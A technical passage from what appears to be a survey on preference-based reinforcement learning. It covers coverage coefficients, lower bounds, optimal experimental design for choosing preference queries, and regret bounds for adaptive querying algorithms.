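For linear rewards, C is at most ‖φ(π_tar) − φ(μ_ref)‖_{Σ⁻¹}, where φ(μ_ref) is the average feature vector of the reference. Up to logarithmic factors, the logarithm of the class size is of order d, so the result agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues. In the linear case, the data can cover a target that never appears in them. For example, the option (0,1) in the failure example is in none of the comparisons, but its coefficient relative to (0,0) is about 1, because the difference between (0,1) and (0,0) is the same as the difference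 between (1,1) and (1,0).

C is zero if the target and the reference coincide, which means that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference with high probability. This is one reason why Zhan and colleagues recommend μ₁ as the reference, since the learner then does at least as well as that half of its data. With this choice, C² is also at most

C_tr = max_τ d^{π_tar}(τ) / μ₀(τ),

where d^{π_tar}(τ) is the probability that the target policy produces τ. C_tr is the per-trajectory coverage coefficient. If the reward may be any function of the trajectory, C² can be as large as C_tr.

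### Lower bounds for fixed data

For linear rewards, no method can improve much on the dependence on coverage. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound for problems whose coverage coefficient (relative to v = 0) is at most Λ. For every d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n above a constant times dΛ², there is a feature map for which every method has a shortfall of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on at least one such problem. Guaranteeing an accuracy of ε therefore takes on the order of Λ²d/ε² comparisons.

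The printed proof contains a slip, since one of its actions is best under every candidate reward, but a simpler problem gives the same rate. The agent starts in one of d equally likely situations. In each, it chooses between a safe option with reward 0 and a risky one with reward Δ or −Δ, and the sign is unknown. Only a share 1/Λ² of the comparisons set a risky option against the safe one, and the rest compare an option with itself. Of n comparisons, n/(dΛ²) are therefore informative about each sign. When Δ is about √(dΛ²/n), the learner often infers the wrong sign from so few comparisons, and its average loss is a constant fraction of Δ. The coverage coefficient of the best policy relative to the safe option is at most Λ.

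In problems with many steps, C_tr can be enormous. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include a numerical reward at every step, usually relies on a milder coefficient,

C_st = max over s, a and h of d_h^{π_tar}(s, a) / μ_{0,h}(s, a),

which compares how often the target policy and the data take action a in state s at step h. Zhan and colleagues state that, for every S ≥ 1, A ≥ 2, H ≥ 1 and C ≥ 1, there are an environment, a target policy and a data distribution with C_st = C and C_tr = C^H. (The example in their proof has an infinite C_tr instead.) It is easy to construct a case with exactly these values. Let there be one state, let the target always take action 1, and let the data policy take action 1 with probability 1/C at each step, independently of its earlier actions. With C = 2 and H = 20, the per-step coefficient is 2 and the per-trajectory coefficient is about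 a million.

Zhan and colleagues prove that a small C_st is not enough in general. For every C > 1 and H ≥ 2, there is a distribution μ₁ for which any learner, even one that knows μ₁, has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1). The worst case is over environments whose rewards add up over steps and over distributions μ₀ for which the best policy has C_st ≤ C. The bound does not depend on n, so more answers cannot lower it.

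The running example shows why. Suppose the data contain only the trajectories (1,0) and (0,1), in equal numbers. Each action then appears half the time at each step, so C_st = 2. But the only non-zero difference vectors are (1,−1) and its negative, which give no information about θ₁ + θ₂. Consider two possible rewards, one that gives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0 at each step, and one that does the reverse. Both trajectories have a total reward of 1 under either, so each answer has probability 1/2 and the learner cannot tell the two rewards apart. The best policy takes the rewarded action twice and earns 2. Any policy's values under the two rewards add up to 2, so the learner must fall short by at least 1 under one of them.

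Another theorem by Zhan and colleagues gives a lower bound in terms of C_tr. For every C > 1 and H ≥ 1, there is a distribution μ₁ such that any learner that knows μ₁ has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least a constant times min(C − 1, √((C − 1)/n)). The worst case is over all environments and distributions μ₀ for which the best policy has C_tr ≤ C. When C is at least 2, reaching a small shortfall ε therefore takes at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons. The growth with C_tr matches FREEHAND's bound, where C denotes a different quantity whose square is at most C_tr.

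This theorem shows that the dependence on C_tr is unavoidable if the reward may be any function of the trajectory. It does not show that additive rewards require C^H comparisons when the per-step coefficient is C. In its hard environment, the trajectory that always takes one particular action has reward ½ + x or ½ − x, and every other trajectory has reward ½. For H > 1, no sum of per-step rewards has this form.

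### When per-step coverage is enough

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a bound for preference data that depends on coverage only through C_st. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the shortfall of their learner is of order H²√(C_st/n), multiplied by constants that describe the preference model. About H⁴C_st/ε² comparisons are then enough, up to those constants. This appears to contradict the theorem that per-step coverage can leave a constant error. The results differ in where the trajectories come from and in what the reward may look like:

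| Result | Source of the two trajectories in a pair | Reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, FREEHAND | Independent, from any two distributions | Any function of the trajectory in the class | C²κ² log N/ε² are enough |
| Zhan and colleagues, per-step lower bound | Independent, both from one distribution that no Markov policy produces | Sum over steps | No number is enough |
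| Zhan and colleagues, per-trajectory lower bound | Independent, both from one distribution | Function of the whole trajectory | C_tr/ε² are necessary |
| Ren and Xie | Independent, both from one Markov policy | Sum over steps | H⁴C_st/ε² are enough, up to preference constants |

A Markov policy chooses each action based only on the current state and step. Additive rewards cannot resolve the conflict, because the rewards in the per-step lower bound are also additive. Using a single distribution for both trajectories cannot resolve it either, because the hard case does the same. Ren and Xie also assume that their reward class contains the true reward and that their class of value functions is rich enough, but a learner could meet both conditions in an environment with one state and two actions.

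This leaves the Markov policy. A data-collecting agent that produces only (1,0) and (0,1) has to remember its first action and then take the opposite one. An agent in a single state that tosses a fair coin at each step has the same action frequencies at each step, but it also produces (1,1) and (0,0) a quarter of the time each. Comparisons involving those trajectories give information about θ₁ + θ₂.

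This relies on a general inequality that *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) introduced for data with one total reward per trajectory. Ren and Xie use a sharper version, which has a short proof in the form needed here. Let G(τ) be the error of a candidate reward summed over the steps of a trajectory τ, and let μ be the Markov policy that produced the data. Let A_h(s, a) be the change in the expected total error if the agent takes action a in state s at step h, instead of choosing as μ would, and follows μ afterwards. Since μ has no memory, A_h depends on s and a but not on what happened before.

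As μ runs, each action and each transition revises the expected total error. These revisions are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and those due to actions alone give

Var_μ(G) ≥ Σ_h E_μ[A_h²].

For any other policy π, the difference E_π[G] − E_μ[G] equals Σ_h E_π[A_h], a standard identity known as the performance difference lemma. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the definition of C_st then give

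(E_π[G] − E_μ[G])² ≤ H Σ_h E_π[A_h²] ≤ H C_st Σ_h E_μ[A_h²] ≤ H C_st Var_μ(G).

The left-hand side is the squared numerator of FREEHAND's coverage coefficient with μ as the reference. For two independent trajectories from μ, the squared denominator is 2 Var_μ(G), so C² ≤ H C_st/2. Per-step coverage is therefore enough for FREEHAND itself if rewards add up over steps and the data come from one Markov policy. For the coin-tossing data with H = 20, a direct calculation gives C² = 10, while C_tr is about a million.

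A learner that knows the dynamics does not need Ren and Xie's assumption about value functions, which they make because their learner does not know the transition probabilities. In both cases, good coverage does not remove the curvature constant κ, which can grow exponentially with H. Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed and include this dependence in their constants.

The Markov condition is easy to violate in practice. Suppose half of the trajectories come from a policy that always takes action 1 and then action 0, and the other half from a policy that takes them in the reverse order. Both policies are Markov, but the pooled data are exactly the data in the hard case. A log that combines several versions of an agent could have the same problem.

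The way in which someone pairs the trajectories matters as well. If the coin-tossing agent's trajectories reach the labeller only in pairs with equal numbers of 1s, the difference vectors are again (1,−1), its negative and zero, although each trajectory on its own looks like a fair sample. On the other hand, the two trajectories need not come from the same policy. If they are independent and come from different Markov policies, the argument still works with one of those policies as the reference, provided that it covers the target at each step. (The factor of ½ in the bound on C² is then lost.)

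Additive rewards are also essential. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory has reward 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. The learner can need at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8, even if it sees each outcome directly, transitions are deterministic, and C_st is at most 2. Anyone who knows the outcomes of two trajectories can simulate a labeller's comparison of them, so a learner that sees only comparisons can need at least half that number of comparisons, since each covers two trajectories.

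### Computing the pessimistic policy

How hard it is to plan for the worst case depends on the form of the reward. With finitely many states and known dynamics, a policy corresponds to a table of probabilities, one for each state, action and step, and the possible tables form a polytope. If the features add up over steps, φ(π) is linear in this table. The pessimistic score for linear rewards is then concave, because it is a linear function minus a norm, so standard convex optimisation can maximise it. If the confidence set is a short list of additive rewards, the problem is a linear program.

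FREEHAND's planning step is computationally hard for general reward classes. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty on rewards that fit the answers poorly, then alternating between gradient steps that improve the policy and ones that make the reward less favourable. They offer this as a practical approximation, without a guarantee.

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, supply a guarantee for a method of this kind. They point out that a penalty based on the likelihood does not ensure statistical efficiency unless its weight is right. Their penalty is the average of

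|(r(τ) − r(τ′)) − (r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′))|

over pairs of trajectories from the data policy. These pairs need no labels. When the transitions are known, each round of the algorithm has three parts:

1. Simulate the current policy, and find the reward that minimises the policy's value relative to the data plus a multiple of the penalty.
2. Estimate by simulation how good each action is under that reward.
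3. Multiply the probability of each action by an exponential function of its estimated value, and rescale.

This version outputs the average of the policies from all rounds. Kang and Oh use it as a step towards their main algorithm, which estimates the transitions from data. The guarantee still depends on C_tr. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) restates the main algorithm's sample complexity, in which the term for learning the reward is of order C_tr²κ²H log|R|/ε², where |R| is the number of candidate rewards. FREEHAND's bound grows only linearly in C_tr, so a coefficient of 100 contributes a factor of at most 100 to FREEHAND's bound and 10,000 to the main algorithm's.

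Wang and Zhou use a similar penalty but avoid fitting a separate value function. Their bound for the reward is of order C_R²κ² log N/ε², where C_R is a ratio of average absolute errors and can be as large as C_tr. FREEHAND's coefficient has a root-mean-square error in the denominator and is at most √C_tr. Wang and Zhou's theorem also requires a penalty weight of order C_R, which the learner cannot compute because it depends on the true reward.

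Both methods avoid optimising over an explicit confidence set, but they must still minimise a penalised objective over the whole reward class in every round. For linear rewards this problem is convex, because the objective is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values. For neural networks it is not convex, and gradient descent may not find the minimum that the proofs assume.

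## Choosing a batch of queries before seeing any answer

With fixed data, the number of comparisons a learner needs depends on a coverage coefficient that it can't influence and that may be very large. A learner that picks its own queries can keep this coefficient small, even if it sends them all to the labeller at once. The information matrix depends on the queries but not on the answers, so the learner can calculate in advance how much it would learn about each direction of the reward from any list of queries. Statisticians call this way of choosing queries optimal experimental design. Batches are also convenient for human labellers, who can work in parallel without waiting for an algorithm to choose the next pair.

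### Dividing the queries between directions

Suppose the learner may ask about any difference vector x in some set 𝒳, and that it gives x a share w(x) of its n queries. The average outer product of the batch is then

M(w) = Σₓ w(x) xxᵀ.

M(w) is the matrix written as Σ in the earlier bounds, but the learner now controls it. The normalised variance of a vector x is xᵀM(w)⁻¹x. If all answers were equally noisy, the variance of the estimated reward difference along x would be proportional to this number divided by n.

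A D-optimal design is a choice of shares that maximises the determinant of M(w), and so minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. A G-optimal design minimises the largest normalised variance of any vector in 𝒳. An agent that has to act needs G-optimality, because its policy may depend on any direction. A D-optimal design is easier to compute, because the logarithm of the determinant is a smooth concave function of the shares. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) proved in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* that, if 𝒳 spans the space, the same designs satisfy both criteria and their largest normalised variance is exactly d.

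The proof is short. For any shares, the average normalised variance of the queried vectors is

Σₓ w(x) xᵀM(w)⁻¹x = trace(M(w)⁻¹M(w)) = d,

so the largest cannot be below d. If the learner moves a small share of its queries to some vector x, the logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate xᵀM(w)⁻¹x − d. At a D-optimal design no such move can help, so no vector has a normalised variance above d. Because the function is concave, a design that no small move can improve is optimal, which gives the converse.

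Kiefer and Wolfowitz studied ordinary regression, in which every observation has the same noise. For preference answers, their theorem therefore applies to M(w), not to the Fisher information, and the curvature constant κ is still needed to account for the difference between the two.

### What known dynamics contribute

To compute a design, the learner has to know 𝒳 before it asks anything. With known dynamics it does, since the model determines which trajectories are possible and the features of each. The guarantee also extends from trajectories to policies. Imagine running two policies π and π′ from the same randomly drawn initial state. The average of φ(τ) − φ(τ′) over such runs is φ(π) − φ(π′), so the difference between two policies is a weighted average of difference vectors. A norm of an average is at most the average of the norms, and therefore

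‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖²_{M(w)⁻¹} ≤ d

for every pair of policies, including random and history-dependent ones. The learner only needs queries whose two trajectories share an initial state.

*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when the learner doesn't know the available pairs in advance. A language model produces several responses to each prompt. The prompts arrive one at a time, and the learner has to pick a pair of responses to each. For every prompt but the last, the responses differ only in the first feature, and for the last they differ only in the second. The learner therefore gets only one answer about the second feature's weight in the reward, however many prompts there are. The rewards in that last comparison differ by 2, so the answer is wrong 12% of the time, and acting on a wrong answer loses 2 in reward.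 If the learner had seen all the prompts beforehand, it could have used half its queries on the last one.

When the dynamics are unknown, the learner must first find out which trajectories it can produce. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this problem, which a later section covers.

### From the design to a query count

The earlier query count for a value difference was proportional to q², the squared norm that the design has just capped at d. It is therefore enough to have

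n ≥ C²κ²d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

or on the order of κ²d²/ε² queries. One factor of d comes from estimating d weights at once, and the other from the worst direction in which two policies can differ. The squared coverage coefficient of FREEHAND, the pessimistic algorithm for fixed data, is likewise at most d for any target and reference policy. Pessimism is no longer necessary, though. The bound holds for all pairs of policies, so it holds for the best policy and whichever policy looks best under θ̂, and the learner can simply plan with its estimate.

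One of the two factors of κ comes from a loose step in the proof. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a confidence ellipsoid with squared radius of order κd log n, compared with κ²d for the earlier one. With the new ellipsoid, the same derivation gives κd²/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

If the learner only has to choose from a finite set Π of policies, it can save most of another factor. Fix one policy in advance as a baseline. By the normal approximation, the estimated difference between any other policy and the baseline has a standard error of at most √(κd/n). All |Π| estimates are then within ε/2 of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

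n ≥ 8κd log(2|Π|/δ) / ε²,

and the policy with the highest estimate is within ε of the best. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove the corresponding bound for ordinary regression without any approximation. For logistic answers, a theorem that Zhao and Jun restate gives an interval of the same form, up to a constant, once the data are informative enough. Under an optimal design this takes on the order of κd² answers, a number that does not depend on ε.

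If the grid world with d = 400 has ten candidate policies and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the finite bound is about 6, while the general bound has a factor of at least 400 in its place. The general bound, which has d², is better when the planner considers every deterministic policy. With 100 cells, four moves and 20 steps, there are 4^2000 such policies if the move may depend on the step, and the logarithm of that number is about 2,800.

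### A batch for the running example

In the running example, the available difference vectors are (1,1), (1,0), (1,−1) and (0,1), up to sign. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that an optimal design on exactly d vectors gives each an equal share, so an optimal design with two queries splits the batch in half. If half the batch compares (1,1) with (0,0) and the other half compares (1,0) with (0,1), then M(w) is the identity matrix. The normalised variance is 2 for (1,1) and (1,−1) and 1 for the other two vectors. The maximum is therefore d = 2, so the design is optimal.

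A query in which the trajectories differ at both steps gives information about both weights. Asking about each step separately, with half the queries on (1,0) against (0,0) and half on (0,1) against (0,0), gives information about only one weight per query. The table compares these allocations with random pairs. Its last column gives the number of answers needed to put the second weight 1.96 standard errors above zero, calculated from the Fisher information at the true weights (1, 0.4).

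| Allocation | Largest normalised variance | Answers needed for the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Half (1,1) against (0,0), half (1,0) against (0,1) | 2 | 128 |
| One of the six pairs at random | 3 | 167 |
| Half (1,0) against (0,0), half (0,1) against (0,0) | 4 | 200 |
| Two trajectories drawn independently | 4 | 223 |

Independent draws do worst because a quarter of them compare a trajectory with itself. Even so, the guarantee needs less than twice as many queries with random pairs as with the design, because random trajectories in this example cover both steps evenly. If the trajectories instead come from an agent that takes action 1 only 1% of the time at each step, the largest normalised variance rises to 101, and the guarantee needs about 50 times as many queries as with the design.

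*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. All but one of L pairs have the same difference vector, and only the remaining pair gives information about another feature. Uniform sampling selects that pair once in L queries, while an optimal design selects it half the time. For L = 1,000, the optimal design selects it 500 times as often.

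### Computing and rounding the shares

If the learner can list the candidate pairs, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm finds a nearly optimal design with little effort:

1. Start with any shares for which M(w) is invertible.
2. Find the vector in 𝒳 with the largest normalised variance.
3. If that variance is at most 2d, stop.
4. Otherwise move some of the total share to that vector, choosing the amount that maximises the determinant, and return to step 2.

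The Washington notes show that each move raises the logarithm of the determinant by at least 1/8, so the algorithm stops within about 40d log d rounds from a suitable starting point. Stopping at 2d instead of d increases the number of queries in the bound by at most a factor of two.

The shares rarely give whole numbers of queries. Rounding each number up preserves the guarantee and adds at most one query for each vector in use. Some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 vectors, so with that design rounding adds at most 3 queries in the running example and 80,200 in the grid world. This is far fewer than d²/ε² when ε is small.

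### Guarantees for a list of candidate pairs

Scheid and colleagues turn this recipe into an algorithm called ODPO. It computes a design over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, sends the rounded batch to the labellers, fits the weights once by penalised maximum likelihood and projects them onto the unit ball. It then picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. The features and the true weights also lie in the unit ball. Suppose that T ≥ d² and that the design's largest normalised variance is within a factor of 3/2 of the optimum. The expected shortfall on the worst prompt is then at most

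30(d + 2)/√T · √log((4T + 1)/d^(1−1/d)) + 31/√T.

The shortfall is therefore of order d/√T, so about d²/ε² labels are enough to reduce it to ε, up to logarithmic factors. Scheid and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on d and T, which a later section covers.

The constant 30 in the formula includes κ. Because the vectors lie in the unit ball, rewards differ by at most 2, which gives κ ≈ 9.5. The proof rounds this up to 10, doubles it to allow for the projection, and multiplies by 3/2 for the approximate design. If rewards could differ by more, the constant would grow with κ. The constant is already too large for the bound to be useful for planning a budget. With d = 2, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 30 million labels.

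Mukherjee and colleagues call their algorithm Dope and judge it by whether it puts every pair in the right order. They also let the labeller rank a list of K items at once, for which they extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from vectors to matrices. With pairs, K = 2, and the squared error in every reward difference is at most of order (d² + d log(1/δ))/n. The expected number of misordered pairs is at most

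Σ exp(−Δ²n/(cd) + d),

where the sum runs over the L pairs, Δ is the reward difference of each and c is a constant. If no |Δ| is below the margin Δ_min, about d(d + log(L/δ))/Δ_min² queries bring this number below δ. The margin takes the place of ε. For labellers who give each item a noisy score, Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound without the extra d in the exponent, so d log(L/δ)/Δ_min² queries are enough, as in the bound for finitely many policies. Their theorem for longer rankings has a factor of K⁶, which they suspect is too large.

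The savings in their experiments are smaller than the factor of 500 in the constructed case. One experiment used 2,000 questions with two answers each from a public Anthropic dataset, with d = 36. Dope needed 300 queries to reach the ranking error that the best alternatives, including uniform sampling, reached with 1,000. On 2,000 questions with five answers each and d = 100, it needed 150 queries where the closest competitor needed 500. In both experiments, a ranking model fitted to the real data generated the responses to the queries, so the results test the choice of queries but not whether the model describes how people respond.

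### When there are too many trajectories to list

An agent with two actions and 50 steps has 2^50 action sequences, so it can't check every pair in step 2 of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Searching over policies instead of trajectories is also hard. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that finding the policy whose features lie furthest from those of a reference policy, in the norm of M(w)⁻¹, means maximising a convex function over a polytope. This is NP-hard in general, and knowing the transition probabilities does not make it easy, whereas ordinary planning is tractable because its objective is linear.

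Linear planning problems can still give an approximate answer if the features add up over steps. Let u₁, …, u_d be the columns of M(w)^(−1/2). The normalised variance of x is the sum of ⟨uᵢ, x⟩² over all i, so at least one term is 1/d of the total or more. For each uᵢ, the learner uses dynamic programming with uᵢ as the reward weights to find the possible trajectories with the highest and lowest totals. Their difference vector maximises ⟨uᵢ, x⟩. Solving these 2d planning problems for each initial state therefore gives a vector whose normalised variance is at least 1/d of the maximum. If Frank–Wolfe uses this search and stops when the vector it finds has normalised variance at most 2d, no vector's normalised variance can exceed 2d². The query count is then of order κd³/ε² with the sharper ellipsoid, so making the computation tractable increases the number of labels by a factor of d.

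Schlaginhaufen and colleagues reach the same rate by randomisation, with an algorithm called RPO. In the version meant for finding a good final policy, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw random reward weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance proportional to the inverse of the information matrix so far (plus a small multiple of the identity).
2. Find a nearly optimal policy for those weights.
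3. Pair one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy, and add the pair to the queries.

The random weights tend to be large in directions that earlier queries covered poorly, so the new policy tends to move in those directions. In each round, with probability at least 0.08, the drawn weights separate the new policy from the previous one at least as strongly as the hard optimisation would. After on the order of κd³/ε² rounds, again up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm averages its estimates of the weights and plans with the average.

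No step in this version of RPO uses an answer, although Schlaginhaufen and colleagues present RPO as an interactive algorithm. The random weights depend only on the earlier difference vectors, so a learner with a model of its environment could generate all the queries first and send them out as one batch.

LRPO-OD, a version for low regret, does use answers but collects them in a small number of batches. It gathers unlabelled trajectory pairs until the determinant of the information matrix has grown by a set factor. Then it greedily selects the pair that raises the determinant most, and can ask about the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant matches what labelling every gathered pair once would have achieved, or when it has selected about as many queries as there are pairs. Its regret bound is the same as RPO's up to a constant. It isn't guaranteed to save queries, but it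 can when many of the gathered pairs are redundant.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They ran 30 rounds with five trajectory pairs each, so RPO used at most 150 preference queries. Over ten runs of each algorithm, the results were competitive with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which evaluated the true reward 4,915,200 times. LRPO-OD used the fewest queries, and in the low-regret experiment it also reached the highest reward. These figures compare feedback, not computation, since the preference learners also ran 30 PPO steps per round on their estimated rewards. The preference answers came from the simulator's built-in reward, and balancing a pole on a cart is an easy task, so the result is weak evidence of how many human labels a harder problem would need.

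### What the learner gives up by deciding in advance

An optimal design favours long difference vectors, which often have large reward differences and therefore predictable answers. This does little harm in the running example, where the true weights are (1, 0.4). But if they were (10, 4), the labeller would prefer (0,0) to (1,1) only about once in 1.2 million answers, and half the batch would provide almost no information. A learner cannot tell these cases apart before seeing any answers. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive design but saw no benefit for pairs in their experiments.

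Another objection, from Zhao and Jun, is that D- and G-optimal designs account for the width of each confidence interval but not its location. If an interval is wide but entirely above zero, the order of that pair is settled and further queries about it are wasted. A pair whose interval contains zero still needs more queries, even if the interval is narrow. Zhao and Jun propose designs weighted by the margin, which a later section explains.

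Fixing the batch in advance can waste most of the queries. Suppose the agent starts in one of 100 situations, each with its own weight and a single choice between two actions. Let 99 of the weights equal 1 and the last equal 0.09. About 20 answers determine the sign of a weight of 1 at 95% confidence, and about 1,900 determine the sign of the small one. The optimal design splits the batch equally, so it needs about 190,000 queries to give the small weight its 1,900. A learner that stopped asking about each weight once its sign was clear would need about 3,900. The difference matters only if the goal is to get every choice right. If all situations are equally likely, choosing wrongly in the last one lowers the average reward by 0.0009, so a learner that only needs an ε-optimal policy, with ε at least 0.0009, could leave that sign undecided.

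## Choosing each query in the light of earlier answers

A learner that waits for each answer before choosing its next query can avoid asking about choices it has already settled. It can also stop running bad policies, which matters when performance is measured by regret. Most theory on adaptive querying in reinforcement learning therefore bounds the regret first and then derives the number of queries from that bound.

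### Keeping every policy that might be best

Pacchiano and colleagues give an algorithm for known dynamics that runs two policies in every round and asks about the two resulting trajectories. Besides the answers, it stores a matrix U, which starts as κλ times the identity, where λ is the weight of the penalty in the estimate. Each round has five steps:

1. **Estimate the weights.** Fit θ̂ to all the answers so far by penalised maximum likelihood, and confine it to the permitted length B.
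2. **Keep every policy that might be best.** Keep π if, for every policy π′, ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − φ(π′)⟩ + γ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖_{U⁻¹} ≥ 0.
3. **Choose the most uncertain pair.** Among the kept policies, find the two, π¹ and π², with the largest ‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖_{U⁻¹}.
4. **Run and ask.** Run both policies once and ask which of the two trajectories is better.
5. **Update.** Add the answer to the data, and add the outer product of φ(π¹) − φ(π²) with itself to U.

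The number γ sets the width of the confidence intervals. A policy drops out only if another policy beats it by more than estimation error could explain. Steps 2, 3 and 5 rely on the known dynamics because they use expected features.

In the running example, with only the four deterministic policies, the algorithm starts by alternating between two comparisons, (1,1) with (0,0) and (1,0) with (0,1), which is the optimal batch design. After n rounds U is close to n times the identity, so the learner knows each weight to within γ/√n. If the estimates are close to the true weights (1, 0.4), the algorithm drops both policies that begin with action 0 after about γ² rounds. It then compares only (1,1) with (1,0), and drops (1,0) after about 6.25γ² rounds in total.

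A learner that kept to the optimal design would also need 6.25γ² rounds to settle the second step. But it would lose 0.7 reward in every round, whereas the adaptive learner loses only 0.2 per round once it has settled the first step. The adaptive learner's total regret is about 1.75γ², compared with 4.4γ² for the learner that kept to the design.

### The regret bound

Let L be the largest length of any trajectory's feature vector. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

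R_T ≤ (4κb + 2α) √(2dT log(1 + TL/(κd))),

where

b = B√λ + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + TL/(κλd))) and α = 20LB√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)).

Both b and α grow as √d, up to logarithmic factors, so for fixed L and B the regret is of order κd√T. A remark after the theorem gives a rate with κ only under a square root, but the theorem's formula contains the product κb, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also cite the result as κd√T.

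The abstract gives yet another rate, SHd√T up to logarithms, which remains in the version that Pacchiano and colleagues published in 2023. The theorem's bound does not depend directly on the number of states or actions, because the proof controls the error in d weights, which controls the error for every policy at once, however many there are. (If the features are visit counts, then d = SA, so the bound depends on both numbers through d.) The bound also depends on the horizon H through L, which can be H times the length of a single step's features, and through κ, where the effect can be exponential.

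The proof has three steps. We assume for now that ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_U ≤ γ in every round, and we write u_t for the uncertainty ‖φ(π¹) − φ(π²)‖_{U⁻¹} of the pair the learner chooses in round t.

1. **The best policy never drops out.** For any π, the true difference ⟨θ⋆, φ(π⋆) − φ(π)⟩ is at least 0. Replacing θ⋆ by θ̂ changes it by at most γ‖φ(π⋆) − φ(π)‖_{U⁻¹}, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So π⋆ passes the test in step 2 of the algorithm.

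2. **The uncertainty of the chosen pair limits the regret of the round.** Let π be any kept policy. It passed the test against π⋆, so its estimated shortfall is at most γ‖φ(π⋆) − φ(π)‖_{U⁻¹}. Its true shortfall exceeds the estimate by at most the same amount. Both π and π⋆ are in the kept set, and no pair in that set is more uncertain than the chosen one. The true shortfall of π is therefore at most 2γu_t, and so is the regret of the round.

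3. **The uncertainties have a small sum.** The update multiplies the determinant of U by 1 + u_t². If κλ ≥ 4L², the determinant can grow by a factor of at most (1 + T/d)^d over T rounds, so the sum of log(1 + u_t²) is at most d log(1 + T/d). The same condition keeps u_t² at or below 1, where u_t² ≤ 2 log(1 + u_t²). The squares therefore sum to at most 2d log(1 + T/d), and by Cauchy–Schwarz the uncertainties themselves sum to at most √(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

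Multiplying this sum by 2γ gives the regret bound. The theorem requires only that the penalty λ be at least L/κ. This is not always enough for the third step, but increasing λ as needed does not change how the bound grows with d and T. It matters more that Pacchiano and colleagues define κ over reward differences only up to LB, because the safe range is again 2LB.

### Expected features and sampled trajectories

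The proof assumed a bound on the error in the norm of the matrix U, which contains the expected policy features that regret depends on. But the labeller compares two sampled trajectories, so the confidence ellipsoid from the likelihood uses V, the information matrix of the sampled difference vectors. The proof therefore has to connect U and V.

U and V can differ in either direction. If two policies both toss a fair coin at each step of the example, their expected features are equal and U does not change, but the sampled trajectories usually differ, so the answer is informative. If one policy takes action 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, they can still produce the same trajectory, in which case U grows and V does not.

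On average, sampling only helps. The expected outer product of a random vector is at least the outer product of its mean, because the difference is a covariance matrix. Bad luck can still make V too small for a while, and a concentration inequality limits by how much. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with high probability,

U ≤ 2V + 84L²d log((1 + 2T)/δ) · I

in every direction, where I is the identity matrix. The error in the norm of V is at most 2κb, and the ordinary distance between θ̂ and θ⋆ is at most 2B because both have length at most B. Together these give ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_U ≤ 4κb + α, so α is the price of judging policies by samples. The printed algorithm uses γ = 2κb + α, which is slightly too small for the proof. Correcting it at most doubles the regret bound.

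If the environment and the policies are deterministic, U and V are the same and γ = 2κb is enough, but the constants are still large. In the running example, with weights of length at most 2 and δ = 0.05, the first policy drops out after about 80,000 rounds, when γ is nearly 300. By contrast, about 20 direct answers determine the sign of the first weight at 95% confidence.

### From regret to a number of queries

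If the regret over T rounds is at most Cd√T, then a policy drawn at random from the 2T that the learner ran has an expected shortfall of at most Cd/√T. This bound falls to ε after C²d²/ε² rounds. Each round uses one query and C is proportional to κ, so κ²d²/ε² queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

The learner can also avoid the random draw by stopping as soon as 2γu_t ≤ ε and returning any kept policy. This works because every kept policy has a shortfall of at most 2γu_t, by the second step of the proof, and the learner can compute u_t before making any query in round t. By the third step, it stops within about 8γ²d log(1 + T/d)/ε² rounds, which is again of order κ²d²/ε².

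A designed batch had the same guarantee, so waiting for answers does not improve the worst-case rate for finding an ε-optimal policy (the next section gives the matching lower bounds), but it does improve the regret. If a learner sends one designed batch of n queries and afterwards always runs the policy that looks best, it can lose a constant amount in each of the first n rounds and about κd/√n in each later one. The best n is of order (κdT)^(2/3), which gives a regret guarantee of the same order, growing as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

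A few rounds of feedback are enough to close this gap. If LRPO-OD, the batched algorithm from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, starts a new batch whenever the determinant of its information matrix has grown by a factor 1 + c, it needs at most

(d / log(1 + c)) · log(1 + TL²/(λd))

batches. With d = 2, L² = 2, λ just above 1 and c = 1, a million rounds need fewer than 40, and the regret still grows as √T.

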